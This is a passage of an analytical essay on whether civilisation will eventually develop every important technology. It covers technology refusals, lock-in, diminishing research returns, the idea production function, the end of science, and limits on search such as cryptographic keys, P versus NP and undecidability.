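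Some earlier refusals lasted longer. Maas mentions the Tokugawa rulers of Japan, who restricted firearms for about 250 years. Historians dispute how strict the policy was, since many villagers kept guns to protect their crops. Japan was also at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and it began to rearm quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. China kept the secret of silk from the West for centuries, until monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople in about 552. Both cases suggest that a refusal or a secret can last for centuries when there is little outside pressure or the necessary material is hard to get.

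Such lists may leave out many cases. Maas points out that people remember the weapons states built but forget the proposals they dropped, and that a quietly abandoned technology may leave no record. But many of the listed cases may not be refusals. Maas has collected about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis. Some of the abandoned projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, had serious practical problems as well as risks.

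### Lock-in

A civilisation could also miss a technology that nobody opposes, because an early choice has made the alternative too costly to take up. The standard model of this comes from the economist Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) supposes that two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. With the numbers that Puffert, in *path dependence*, adapts from Arthur, a buyer gets

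10 + n/10 from the technology they prefer, and 8 + n/10 from the other,

where n is the number of people who have already adopted the technology in question. At first, all buyers choose their favourite. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, however, its lead is worth more than the two points of natural preference, and even people who would have preferred B choose A. From then on everyone buys A.

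Until that happens, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, like a running score of heads against tails. One side is certain to get more than 20 ahead eventually, which takes 441 buyers on average with these numbers. Each technology has an even chance of winning, so someone who knew all the payoffs but not the order of the buyers could not predict the winner.

The worse technology can also win. Suppose each buyer gets a benefit of 10 + n/10 from technology A or 4 + 3n/10 from technology B, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, the next buyer gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if those 90 people had adopted it instead.

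The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of an inferior technology that won, though it may not have been inferior. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, and production reportedly rose by about 74% with it in a US Navy test. But Dvorak was the Navy's own efficiency expert, as the Library of Congress (2023) explains, and officials decided to stay with QWERTY after another government experiment in 1956.

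Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. The ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6%. Puffert replies that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Both sides could be right, since QWERTY may have won largely by accident and still be nearly as good as Dvorak.

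Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that serious mistakes of this kind should be rare, because they create a chance for profit. The owner of technology B could sell it at a loss to the first buyers and raise the price once it had improved. Puffert answers that this works only if somebody knows early enough that B will turn out better, and often nobody knows that about a new technology.

More importantly for the conjecture, these cases concern designs. Even if the Navy's figure had been right, QWERTY would have slowed typists down without stopping anyone from typing. George Stephenson built early railways with track 4 feet 8½ inches wide because he knew that width from horse-drawn coal wagons. Most engineers would have preferred wider track, but trains on Stephenson's gauge now run at 300 kilometres an hour. In Arthur's model, too, A and B do the same job, which is why a buyer can settle for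 the less suitable one. If B could do something important that A could not, people who needed it would have a reason to use B for it, however many others used A.

Lock-in could block a capability that exists only when a great many people switch together, since no single buyer could get it by switching alone. Arthur's example of lock-in, the side of the road people drive on, has this feature. Small rewards to individual drivers would not change the side they drive on, but a government can change it, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved all its traffic from the left to the right in one day. Such a lock-in would be a permanent exception only if every later attempt to organise a switch failed.

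### Do neglected technologies become easy?

Bostrom replies to cases of neglect that general progress eventually makes the missing technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort. The electric car fits this well. Maas writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and lost it partly because petrol engines seemed more masculine, although weak batteries are a simpler explanation. Companies later developed lithium-ion batteries for camcorders, phones and laptops, and in 2008 Tesla's first car ran on thousands of small cells much like those in a laptop. The development of neural networks, the basis of modern AI, may have been delayed for decades because early funding and hardware suited other approaches. Then chips designed for video games made them much cheaper to train.

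In both cases another industry paid for the missing part. We know about these technologies because they came back, and a technology would be much harder to notice if nobody else wanted its missing part. Nuclear power is closer to that situation. According to AI Impacts, regulation raised the cost of building American plants about tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and better phones did little to lower the cost. Neglect can therefore keep a technology expensive, at least until somebody elsewhere takes it up.

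A ban is a harder test for Bostrom's reply than neglect, because enforcers try to prevent even the tiny effort. If a ban cut a technology's discovery rate from 2% a year to a steady 0.02%, discovery would take 5,000 years on average but would still happen eventually. To prevent it for good, the enforcers would have to keep pushing the rate towards zero, even as better tools made discovery easier. Szilard and his colleagues face the same problem in Bostrom's thought experiment.

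### How research could end

The conjecture applies only while research continues, and human extinction is the most obvious way for research to end. Bostrom quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom himself thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25%. He warns that people who expect disaster may be more likely to write books about it. But extinction would not end research if the descendants or machines that replaced humans carried it on.

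The case of collapse is less clear. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a disaster that would leave survivors but prevent them from ever rebuilding civilisation. Repeated collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and he expects such a cycle to break eventually. If it never did, each new civilisation would do research and then lose what it had learned. Whether this refuted the conjecture would depend on whether research that keeps stopping and starting has "effectively ceased", which Bostrom's wording leaves open.

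Technology could also reach a permanent plateau, and then the effect on the conjecture depends on the reason for the plateau.

| How it ends | Does research continue? | What happens to the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | No | Its condition fails |
| Endless collapse and recovery | On and off | Unclear |
| Plateau: no important capability is left to find | Yes | It is true |
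| Plateau: the remaining capabilities are too hard | Yes | It is false |
| Plateau: everyone gives up research | No | Its condition fails |
| A world authority forbids some research for ever | Yes | It is false, if the forbidden capability is important and has no other route |

The last row implies, oddly, that an authority could refute the conjecture by banning a single important line of research and encouraging everything else, but not by banning all research.

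Bostrom lists several difficulties for a deliberate halt. Enough people would have to turn against technology, and their decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years. He adds that enforcing it, through mind control or total surveillance for example, might change the human condition so much that the result would no longer be a plateau. That last difficulty doesn't protect the conjecture, because a surveillance state could transform human life completely and still keep one capability out of everyone's reach. Bostrom allows that a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control might preserve the status quo for a long time.

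A narrow ban might also work without everyone's agreement. If only a few large states can develop a technology, only those states have to refuse it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. But a technology may later become cheap enough for small groups to develop, and the ban would then need much closer surveillance.

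Permanence is the hardest requirement. If a world authority had a 0.1% chance each year of losing the ability to enforce a ban, the chance that the ban would last 10,000 years would be about 0.005%. At a yearly risk of 0.001%, the chance would be about 90%. No government has come close to demonstrating that stability, and even then the risk would add up over longer periods, so a ban would have a chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly risk kept falling.

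## Do diminishing returns bring research to a halt before the end?

A world authority would have to keep enforcing a ban forever. But research could also slow down without any opposition, if each discovery took more resources than the last. People might then keep looking and still never reach the capabilities that require the most resources.

### The rising cost of progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity for several technologies by dividing each technology's yearly rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher salaries would not look like more effort.

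Computer chips are their main example. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, doubling about every two years, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. A researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971, a fall of about 7% a year.

Crops and medicine look similar. The magazine Asterisk reports that yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research aimed at raising them grew by a factor of between six and 24. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease. Research productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25, depending on the disease. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports that research productivity across the whole American economy has fallen by a factor of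 41 since the 1930s.

Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep its economy growing at the same rate. It can't do that for long, because after thirty doublings, or 390 years, it would need a billion times as many researchers.

### What counts as an idea?

Bloom and colleagues assume that a fixed flow of ideas produces a fixed percentage growth rate. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that this assumption determines the result. In 2014 chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast as in 1971. The average researcher had become 64,197 times more productive if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it adds a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues also complain that Bloom and colleagues change the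 definition between cases, using percentages for crops, although yields rose along a straight line, but years of life for medicine.

Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Their result therefore matters less for the Technological Completion Conjecture, which doesn't require exponential growth. A civilisation that adds the same number of transistors every year will still eventually reach any given total.

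Bloom and colleagues' measure also has a timing problem. Alston and Pardey, in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that it divides each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that produces benefits over a long period. If the number of researchers is rising quickly, much of their work will not have produced its benefits yet, so they will look less productive than they are.

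Productivity also depends on more than ideas. If farmers don't buy a better seed, as Asterisk explains, yields stay flat. So Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 1% later got about 0.26% more patents. By 2016, the same rise led to 0.48% more. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, also became more common per dollar. Growth weakened for other reasons, which Fort and colleagues could not fully identify.

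Two other re-estimates support this. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that an extra dollar of R&D in American manufacturing earns about twice what it did in the 1970s, but that inventions become obsolete sooner. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, came out in 1979 and lost its lead to Lotus within a few years. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, found that the productivity of research workers, measured in patent applications, has risen by about 1% a year. They conclude that researchers are short of capital, such as equipment, rather than ideas.

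These studies weaken the claim that ideas in general are getting harder to find, but patents are a doubtful measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting scarcer. The kind of invention has also changed, since manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), there are at least five ways to measure research productivity, and they do not rise and fall together.

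The evidence for rising research costs is strongest within a single line of development, such as fitting more transistors on a chip. But chips replaced vacuum tubes, and a 1945 study of tubes would not have covered them. Perhaps research gets harder within every line while people keep finding new lines.

### The burden of knowledge and crowded fields

Research can take more work even if as many ideas remain as ever. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that scientists face a growing burden of knowledge, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that inventors were making their first invention at a later age and working in larger teams. Five more years of training would cut a forty-year research career to thirty-five. Scientists can shorten their training by specialising, but then they need colleagues who know the rest.

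The burden of learning doesn't have to grow for ever. A good theory can replace many separate facts, as James Clerk Maxwell's equations did for electricity, magnetism and light. Better teaching and search tools help too.

Researchers also slow one another down, because some duplicate work and all have to keep up with what the others publish. In the mathematical model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers must absorb existing knowledge before they can advance it, and the speed of progress grows only as the square root of their number, so a field with a hundred times as many people would advance ten times as fast. The model is simple, but the sociologists Chu and Evans also found slower progress per person in larger fields, even when the fields were equally mature.

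### The idea production function

Economists put these effects into an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, usually an index of productivity, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive they are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains the two exponents:

- **λ (lambda)** is at most 1 and represents the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast.
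- **β (beta)** represents the fishing-out effect. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage growth rate, as in Paul Romer's model of 1990. If β is 1, they add the same amount to A every year. Above 1, even the yearly amount shrinks.

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors and no relation to Benjamin Jones, introduced the fishing-out term in 1995. Romer's model implied that more researchers would mean faster growth, but growth hadn't risen despite a large increase in the number of researchers.

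If L stays constant, the equation has an exact solution. Divide both sides by A^(1−β) and multiply by dt:

A^(β−1) dA = δL^λ dt.

Then add up both sides from time 0, when technology is at level A0, to time t:

(A^β − A0^β)/β = δL^λ t,

which rearranges to

A(t) = (A0^β + βδL^λ t)^(1/β).

The term containing t grows without limit, so A does too. Suppose technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year. The table shows what the same number of researchers would achieve with different values of β.

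| Fishing-out effect (β) | Level after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 7.4 | 490 million | 115 | 345 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 3,100 | 146 | 745 |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 450 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 17,000 | 17 billion |

Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Research productivity for chips fell 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold. In the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold while the economy's productivity rose only about threefold, so the fall was much larger for each percentage point gained.

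There are reasons not to take these values of β too seriously. Fort and colleagues object that economists can make the equation fit any history by choosing a different β for each industry and period. The value also depends on how progress is measured. Measuring chips by the square root of their transistor count, instead of the count itself, would double β without any change in the chips.

The main result still holds after such a change of units. Suppose each capability becomes available once A reaches a certain level, A*. Constant research reaches that level after (A*^β − A0^β)/(βδL^λ) years. This time is finite however large A* is, so diminishing returns of this kind delay the end state but do not prevent it. With β at 3, growth has slowed to 0.03% a year after a thousand years, but it has not stopped.

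The delay may be enormous, though. Seventeen billion years is longer than the universe has existed. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, and in that time constant effort with β at 3 would raise technology to only about 390 times its present level. Seventeen times as many researchers could raise it to 1,000 times in the same period if they did not duplicate one another's work.

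### When the budget runs out

Diminishing returns can prevent completion when effort is limited in total. If λ is 1, reaching level A* takes a fixed amount of work,

(A*^β − A0^β)/(βδ),

measured in researcher-years. A civilisation that runs out of energy, materials or time before it has done that much work will never get there. The hardest important capability sets the requirement, because the conjecture is about all of them.

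Total research effort can also be finite even if effort never reaches zero. Suppose the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year for ever, as it might if the population keeps falling. All the work they ever do adds up to what the starting number would do in a century. Technology therefore levels off at the value in the table's "after 100 years" column, which is 1.9 with β at 3 and 5.4 with β at 0.2. Charles Jones published a similar result about shrinking populations in 2022.

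The conjecture applies only if research has not "effectively ceased", so a civilisation that closes its laboratories does not refute it. A civilisation whose research dwindles for ever would refute it by missing an important capability, unless dwindling counts as effectively ceasing.

Because of the stepping-on-toes effect, a limited amount of research labour produces more progress when it is spread over a longer time. If λ is ½ and a civilisation has 10,000 researcher-years available, its progress depends on √L × t. Ten thousand people working for one year give 100 units, a hundred people working for a century give 1,000, and one person working for 10,000 years gives 10,000. The last plan is unrealistic, since a lone researcher would forget more than they discovered and the equation describes large communities.

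### Rescher's law of costs

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a similar conclusion in *Scientific Progress* (1978), based on how scientists explore nature. They begin with whatever they can study using cheap instruments at ordinary temperatures, pressures and energies. After that, finding something new takes more extreme conditions and more powerful equipment. Rescher argued that the number of first-rate discoveries therefore grows only as the logarithm of the total resources spent, so a steady pace of such discoveries requires exponentially growing resources.

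If each step needs ten times the total spending of the one before, a society with a fixed yearly budget might take its first step after ten years, its second after a hundred and its third after a thousand. The steps get further apart but never stop. Rescher expected science to slow down, but not to end, when its budgets stopped growing exponentially.

His law closely matches the idea production function. When λ is 1 and t is large, A^β is roughly proportional to the total effort so far, so the logarithm of A is roughly 1/β times the logarithm of total effort, plus a constant. If a "step" means a fixed percentage rise in A, each step requires multiplying the total effort by the same factor.

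Particle physics is the clearest case of rising costs. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, built around 1931, fitted in one hand. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva is 27 kilometres in circumference, and a machine of twice the energy with the same magnets would need a ring twice as long. In other fields, costs have fallen. The first human genome cost billions of dollars to sequence, but laboratories can now sequence one for less than a thousand dollars. Rescher could rightly reply that another genome isn't a first-rate discovery, but cheap sequencing made other discoveries affordable, so the cost of the next step in one field can depend heavily on inventions in another.

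### Where diminishing returns come from

The idea production function assumes a fishing-out effect without explaining it. The economist Samuel Kortum gave an explanation in 1997. In his model, research is like drawing techniques at random from a huge urn. The techniques vary in quality, and people use only the best one they have found. If the urn doesn't change, the nth draw has a 1/n chance of setting a record, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce only about 14.4.

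Keeping records coming at a steady rate therefore takes an exponentially growing number of draws. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) reports what looks like this pattern. Measured by the disruption index across 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents, the average paper became much less disruptive between 1945 and 2010, falling from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously.

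Park and colleagues doubt that science has run out of easy discoveries, because it seems unlikely that every field would run out at a similar rate. They suspect that researchers are drawing on too narrow a range of earlier work. Their measurements are also disputed. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets the maximum disruption score of 1, because no later paper can be counted as citing those references. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that such papers are more common in the early data and account for much of the decline. These papers would also inflate the early count of highly disruptive works, so the finding that this number stayed constant is uncertain too.

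How much better each record is depends on what the urn contains:

- **Many very good techniques.** If the chance that a technique is better than x is x^(−α), the best of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α at 3, finding something twice as good takes eight times as many draws. This is the idea production function with β at 3.
- **Few very good techniques.** If the chance falls off as e^(−x), the best grows only as the logarithm of n. Each further unit of quality takes 2.7 times as many draws in total.
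- **A maximum quality.** The best technique gets ever closer to the limit, as engines do to Carnot's. More draws hardly matter by then, but people have most of what there was to get.

In the first two cases, a constant number of researchers can eventually reach any level. In the third, they can get as close to the maximum as they like.

Kortum's urn always has the same contents, whereas real inventions supply parts for other inventions. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory, researchers make new ideas by combining old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs. If every pair yielded a new idea, there would be 55 ideas and 1,485 pairs. The number of possible combinations soon grows far faster than anyone's ability to try them, so on this account a civilisation doesn't run out of things to try. Weitzman concluded that the limit on growth is instead the effort of turning possible ideas into working ones.

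In 2023 Charles Jones combined Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. He treated a technology as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, which gives 2^N possible recipes. If very good recipes are rare, as in the urn where the chance of exceeding quality x falls off as e^(−x), the best of 2^N recipes has a quality of about ln(2^N), or 0.69 × N. Quality rises only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, but that number grows exponentially with N, so quality rises in proportion to N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe, which means that combining ingredients can sustain exponential progress even when good ideas are rare.

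That result still requires the number of ingredients to grow exponentially, which in Jones's model takes more and more researchers. If a fixed number of researchers adds a fixed number of ingredients each year, quality rises linearly, as in the table's row for β = 1. Jones also assumes that people find the best of all the possible recipes. A hundred ingredients allow about 10^30 recipes, so somebody would need a theory that rules out nearly all of them without trial. If trying recipes is the bottleneck, Weitzman's limit applies and progress is slower than Jones's formula suggests.

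### The end of science

Some writers, including the molecular biologist Gunther Stent in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), have argued that science will stop because it succeeds. Some sciences have a bounded subject. Geographers can finish mapping the continents, and Stent thought biologists, having worked out the genetic code, had only a few large questions left, such as how life began and how brains work. Physics might have no such boundary, but Stent expected it to run into limits of cost and human understanding. He also thought affluence would weaken people's drive to discover things.

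The science journalist John Horgan took up the argument in *The End of Science* (1996). He held that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, including evolution, relativity, quantum mechanics, the structure of DNA and the Big Bang, and that later work would mostly fill in details. He expected physicists who wanted more to turn to theories that no experiment could test. In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces of nature by 2020, and Horgan won.

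The outcome of the bet fits two explanations. There may be no deeper theory to find, or there may be one that physicists lack the resources to test, since string theory makes its most distinctive predictions at energies far beyond any accelerator. *Below the Surface* draws the same distinction for research in general, between having less left to find and needing more resources to reach the frontier. Only capabilities that people keep seeking but can never muster the resources to achieve would count against the conjecture.

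From the inside, a field with nothing left to discover can look identical to one that lacks the tools to discover more, but a much better instrument may help to tell them apart. Satellites have photographed the whole surface of the Earth without finding another continent, which is good evidence that geographers had already found them all. But when DNA sequencing became cheap, geneticists quickly found things that nobody had been looking for. In 2010 they identified a previously unknown group of ancient humans, the Denisovans, from a finger bone found in a Siberian cave.

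Even a complete set of physical laws would leave most of technology undiscovered, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't tell you how to win. Chemists have known the basic equations that govern ordinary molecules since the 1920s, and they are still inventing drugs, batteries and plastics. Horgan accepted that applied science would go on for a long time.

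## Are there possible technologies that no search could find?

A cure for some disease may be hidden among far more molecules than any civilisation could test. If people still hadn't found it after what Bostrom calls "an indefinitely prolonged development effort", the cure would be an unreachable capability.

### More candidates than the universe could count

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living cells build nearly all their proteins from 20 kinds. That allows 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of 100 amino acids, and many natural proteins are longer.

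The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how much computing could have happened since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to

2E / (πħ)

elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly. Lloyd applied the limit to all the matter in the observable universe and got at most about 10^120 operations so far. If every one of them had tested a different protein, they would have covered one chain in ten billion.

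Lloyd's total rises with the square of the universe's age, because more galaxies come into view. In his model, a universe 100,000 times as old could therefore have tested all 10^130 chains. In reality, the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much more matter will ever come into view. Even the older universe in his model would have too many chains to test if they were eight units longer, because there would be 26 billion times as many.

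### Searching with clues

The number of candidates matters less than the fraction that work. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion random proteins and looked for ones that stick to ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. They found four unrelated families that do, and estimated that about one random sequence in 100 billion would. Finding such a protein should therefore take about 10^11 tests, not 10^130. Proteins for more demanding jobs are rarer, and estimates of how much rarer differ enormously.

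Feedback from partial success can shorten a search further. A lock with 100 dials, each with 20 positions, has the same 10^130 combinations. If the lock opens only when every dial is right and gives no other feedback, a burglar has to try combinations at random. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the burglar needs at most 2,000 turns. Evolution gets somewhat similar feedback, because natural selection preserves small improvements that later mutations can build on. The feedback is less reliable for proteins than for the lock, however, because the units affect one another, and two changes that help separately can do harm together.

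People can also search with clues, and now AI models can too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes small proteins that its models designed to stick to five chosen targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the results. Of 322 designs tested in a laboratory, 35, or about 11%, bound their targets, and every target had at least one success. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, achieved 19% in its original paper, but in a different experiment. OpenAI's models did better when they rewrote the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, presumably because they started from proteins that already worked. Of the 182 new versions, 128, or 70%, worked.

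The 11% success rate covers only the candidates that were tested. Specialised programs supplied the amino-acid sequences for the model's shapes and chose which candidates to test. Those programs had learned from natural proteins, so evolution had already done part of the search. Sticking to a target is also easier than many other jobs, such as speeding up a chemical reaction. Even so, the experiment shows that an enormous number of candidates does not by itself prevent a search from succeeding. A capability is out of reach only if working devices are extremely rare and failed attempts give no clues to finding them.

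### A lock without clicks

Cryptographers deliberately make locks that are hard to open by search. A common kind of encryption uses a secret key of 256 random bits, so there are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible keys. With a good cipher, decrypting a message with a key that has one wrong bit produces the same sort of gibberish as using a key that is wrong throughout. A device that contains the right key is certainly possible, since the owner has a chip that stores those 32 bytes.

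A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 4 × 10^48 years to try every possible 256-bit key. Lloyd's limit on computing speed doesn't rule out the search, though. A computer made from the entire mass of the Earth and running at that limit would finish in about four days, even if each key took 10,000 operations. Nobody has any idea how to build one, and the key's owner could defeat it by switching to a 512-bit key. That gives about 10^154 possibilities, which is 10^34 times Lloyd's total number of operations for the whole universe.

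Aaronson notes above every post on his blog, including *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all the solutions in parallel. The best general quantum method, which Lov Grover found in 1996, takes roughly √N steps to search N candidates. Finding a 512-bit key would therefore take about 2^256 steps, as many as an ordinary search for a 256-bit key. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better without exploiting some weakness in the cipher.

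Finding a weakness in a cipher might not be enough to break it in practice either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, describes an algorithm that Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026. The algorithm could break one rarely used cipher, but only on a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

### What P versus NP would settle

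The question of whether every such lock must have a shortcut is close to the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines an employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form roughly 10^2,200 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. The problem is one of tens of thousands now known to belong to the family of equivalent problems that Cook and Levin discovered.

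If P equals NP, there is a method for finding any solution that a computer can quickly check, in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. It would find secret keys and, as Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. But a computer can't check whether a drug is safe without a reliable model of the human body, so P = NP would not eliminate the need for clinical trials.

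The method might also be useless in practice. If it took n^32 steps to find an n-bit key, finding a 256-bit key would take 256^32 = 2^256 steps, as many as trying every key.

Something similar happened in October 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis of 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, called clauses, that each mention three variables. According to the hypothesis, the work must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the model found an algorithm whose exponent grows only as n log log n / √(log n). Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that this algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only for inputs with at least 2^131071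 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so the discovery makes no difference for any input that fits in a computer's memory.

A proof that P does not equal NP would show that no method is fast on every case of the hardest NP problems. It would not show that typical cases are hard, which is what a cipher requires. Nor would it show that factoring large numbers is hard, because nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest NP problems. Programs already solve many practical 3-SAT problems with huge numbers of variables, although no known method is fast on every 3-SAT problem. Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, people are running out of real problems for which they would need P = NP.

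As of 3 December 2026, no one had proved whether P equals NP. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, called VP ≠ VNP, which shows that additions and multiplications alone can't compute a certain function of a matrix in a reasonable number of steps. Fortnow argues in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result doesn't carry over to P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers may be much more powerful than the algebraic kind. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

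### Is a secret key an important basic capability?

A key opens one person's files, so finding it is hardly an important or basic capability. The ability to break *any* cipher would be important and basic. But if some ciphers have no shortcut, a universal codebreaker would have to perform more operations than the universe allows, so it would fail Bostrom's requirement that a technology be consistent with material constraints. On that assumption, neither capability is an exception to the conjecture.

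A codebreaker can also steal the key or persuade its owner to hand it over. Bostrom's point about indirect routes applies here, because people usually want the contents of the message rather than the key.

An exception would have to lack clues, as the key does, and be as important as the codebreaker. Suppose exactly one recipe in 10^150 gives a material that carries electricity without resistance at room temperature, and every similar recipe gives ordinary ceramic. The material would transform power grids, but nobody would ever find it. Real materials are rarely like that. When Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986, other laboratories changed the ingredients and soon found relatives that worked at much higher temperatures. Cryptographers work hard to remove clues from a cipher, but nobody has removed them from natural materials. This is a reason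 to expect that materials will usually offer clues, though it doesn't guarantee that they always will.

### Questions with no general answer

There are mathematical problems that no amount of computing can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof that no program can do this goes back to Alan Turing.

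Suppose somebody had written such a tester. A programmer could use it to write a second program, called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary runs the tester to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

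In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf extended this to materials. A material's spectral gap is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy state to the next one up, and whether there is a gap strongly affects how the material behaves near absolute zero. They described an infinite grid of quantum particles whose interactions imitate a computer, so whether the grid has a gap depends on whether the computer's program stops. A method that could determine whether each possible material has a gap would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

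Both results rule out a single test that works for everything. People can still discover a particular program that stops, because they can run it until it does, and a physicist can make a sample of a particular material and measure it. The samples are finite, whereas the theorem is about infinite grids. The theorem still matters in practice, because a grid can show no sign of its true behaviour at any size that physicists simulate and then change abruptly at a larger one.

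Some properties are harder to confirm. For example, no finite trial can establish that a program will *never* crash. But engineers don't have to judge every possible program. They need only one that does the job, and they can stick to programs simple enough for a proof.

### Systems without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour faster than by running it. His standard example starts with a row of black and white cells. A fixed rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row based on the three cells above it. Under the rule he numbered 30, the pattern looks random, and nobody has found a much quicker way to work out the colour of the central cell in the millionth row than computing the rows one by one.

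If a machine is like this, its designers can't calculate in advance what it will do, but they can build it and watch, which makes each trial slower. A thousand laboratories whose tests take a year each can try only 100,000 designs in a century, while a computer might try that many in a second. Irreducibility therefore makes clues more valuable, and it could become a barrier if the only adequate test took longer than civilisations last.

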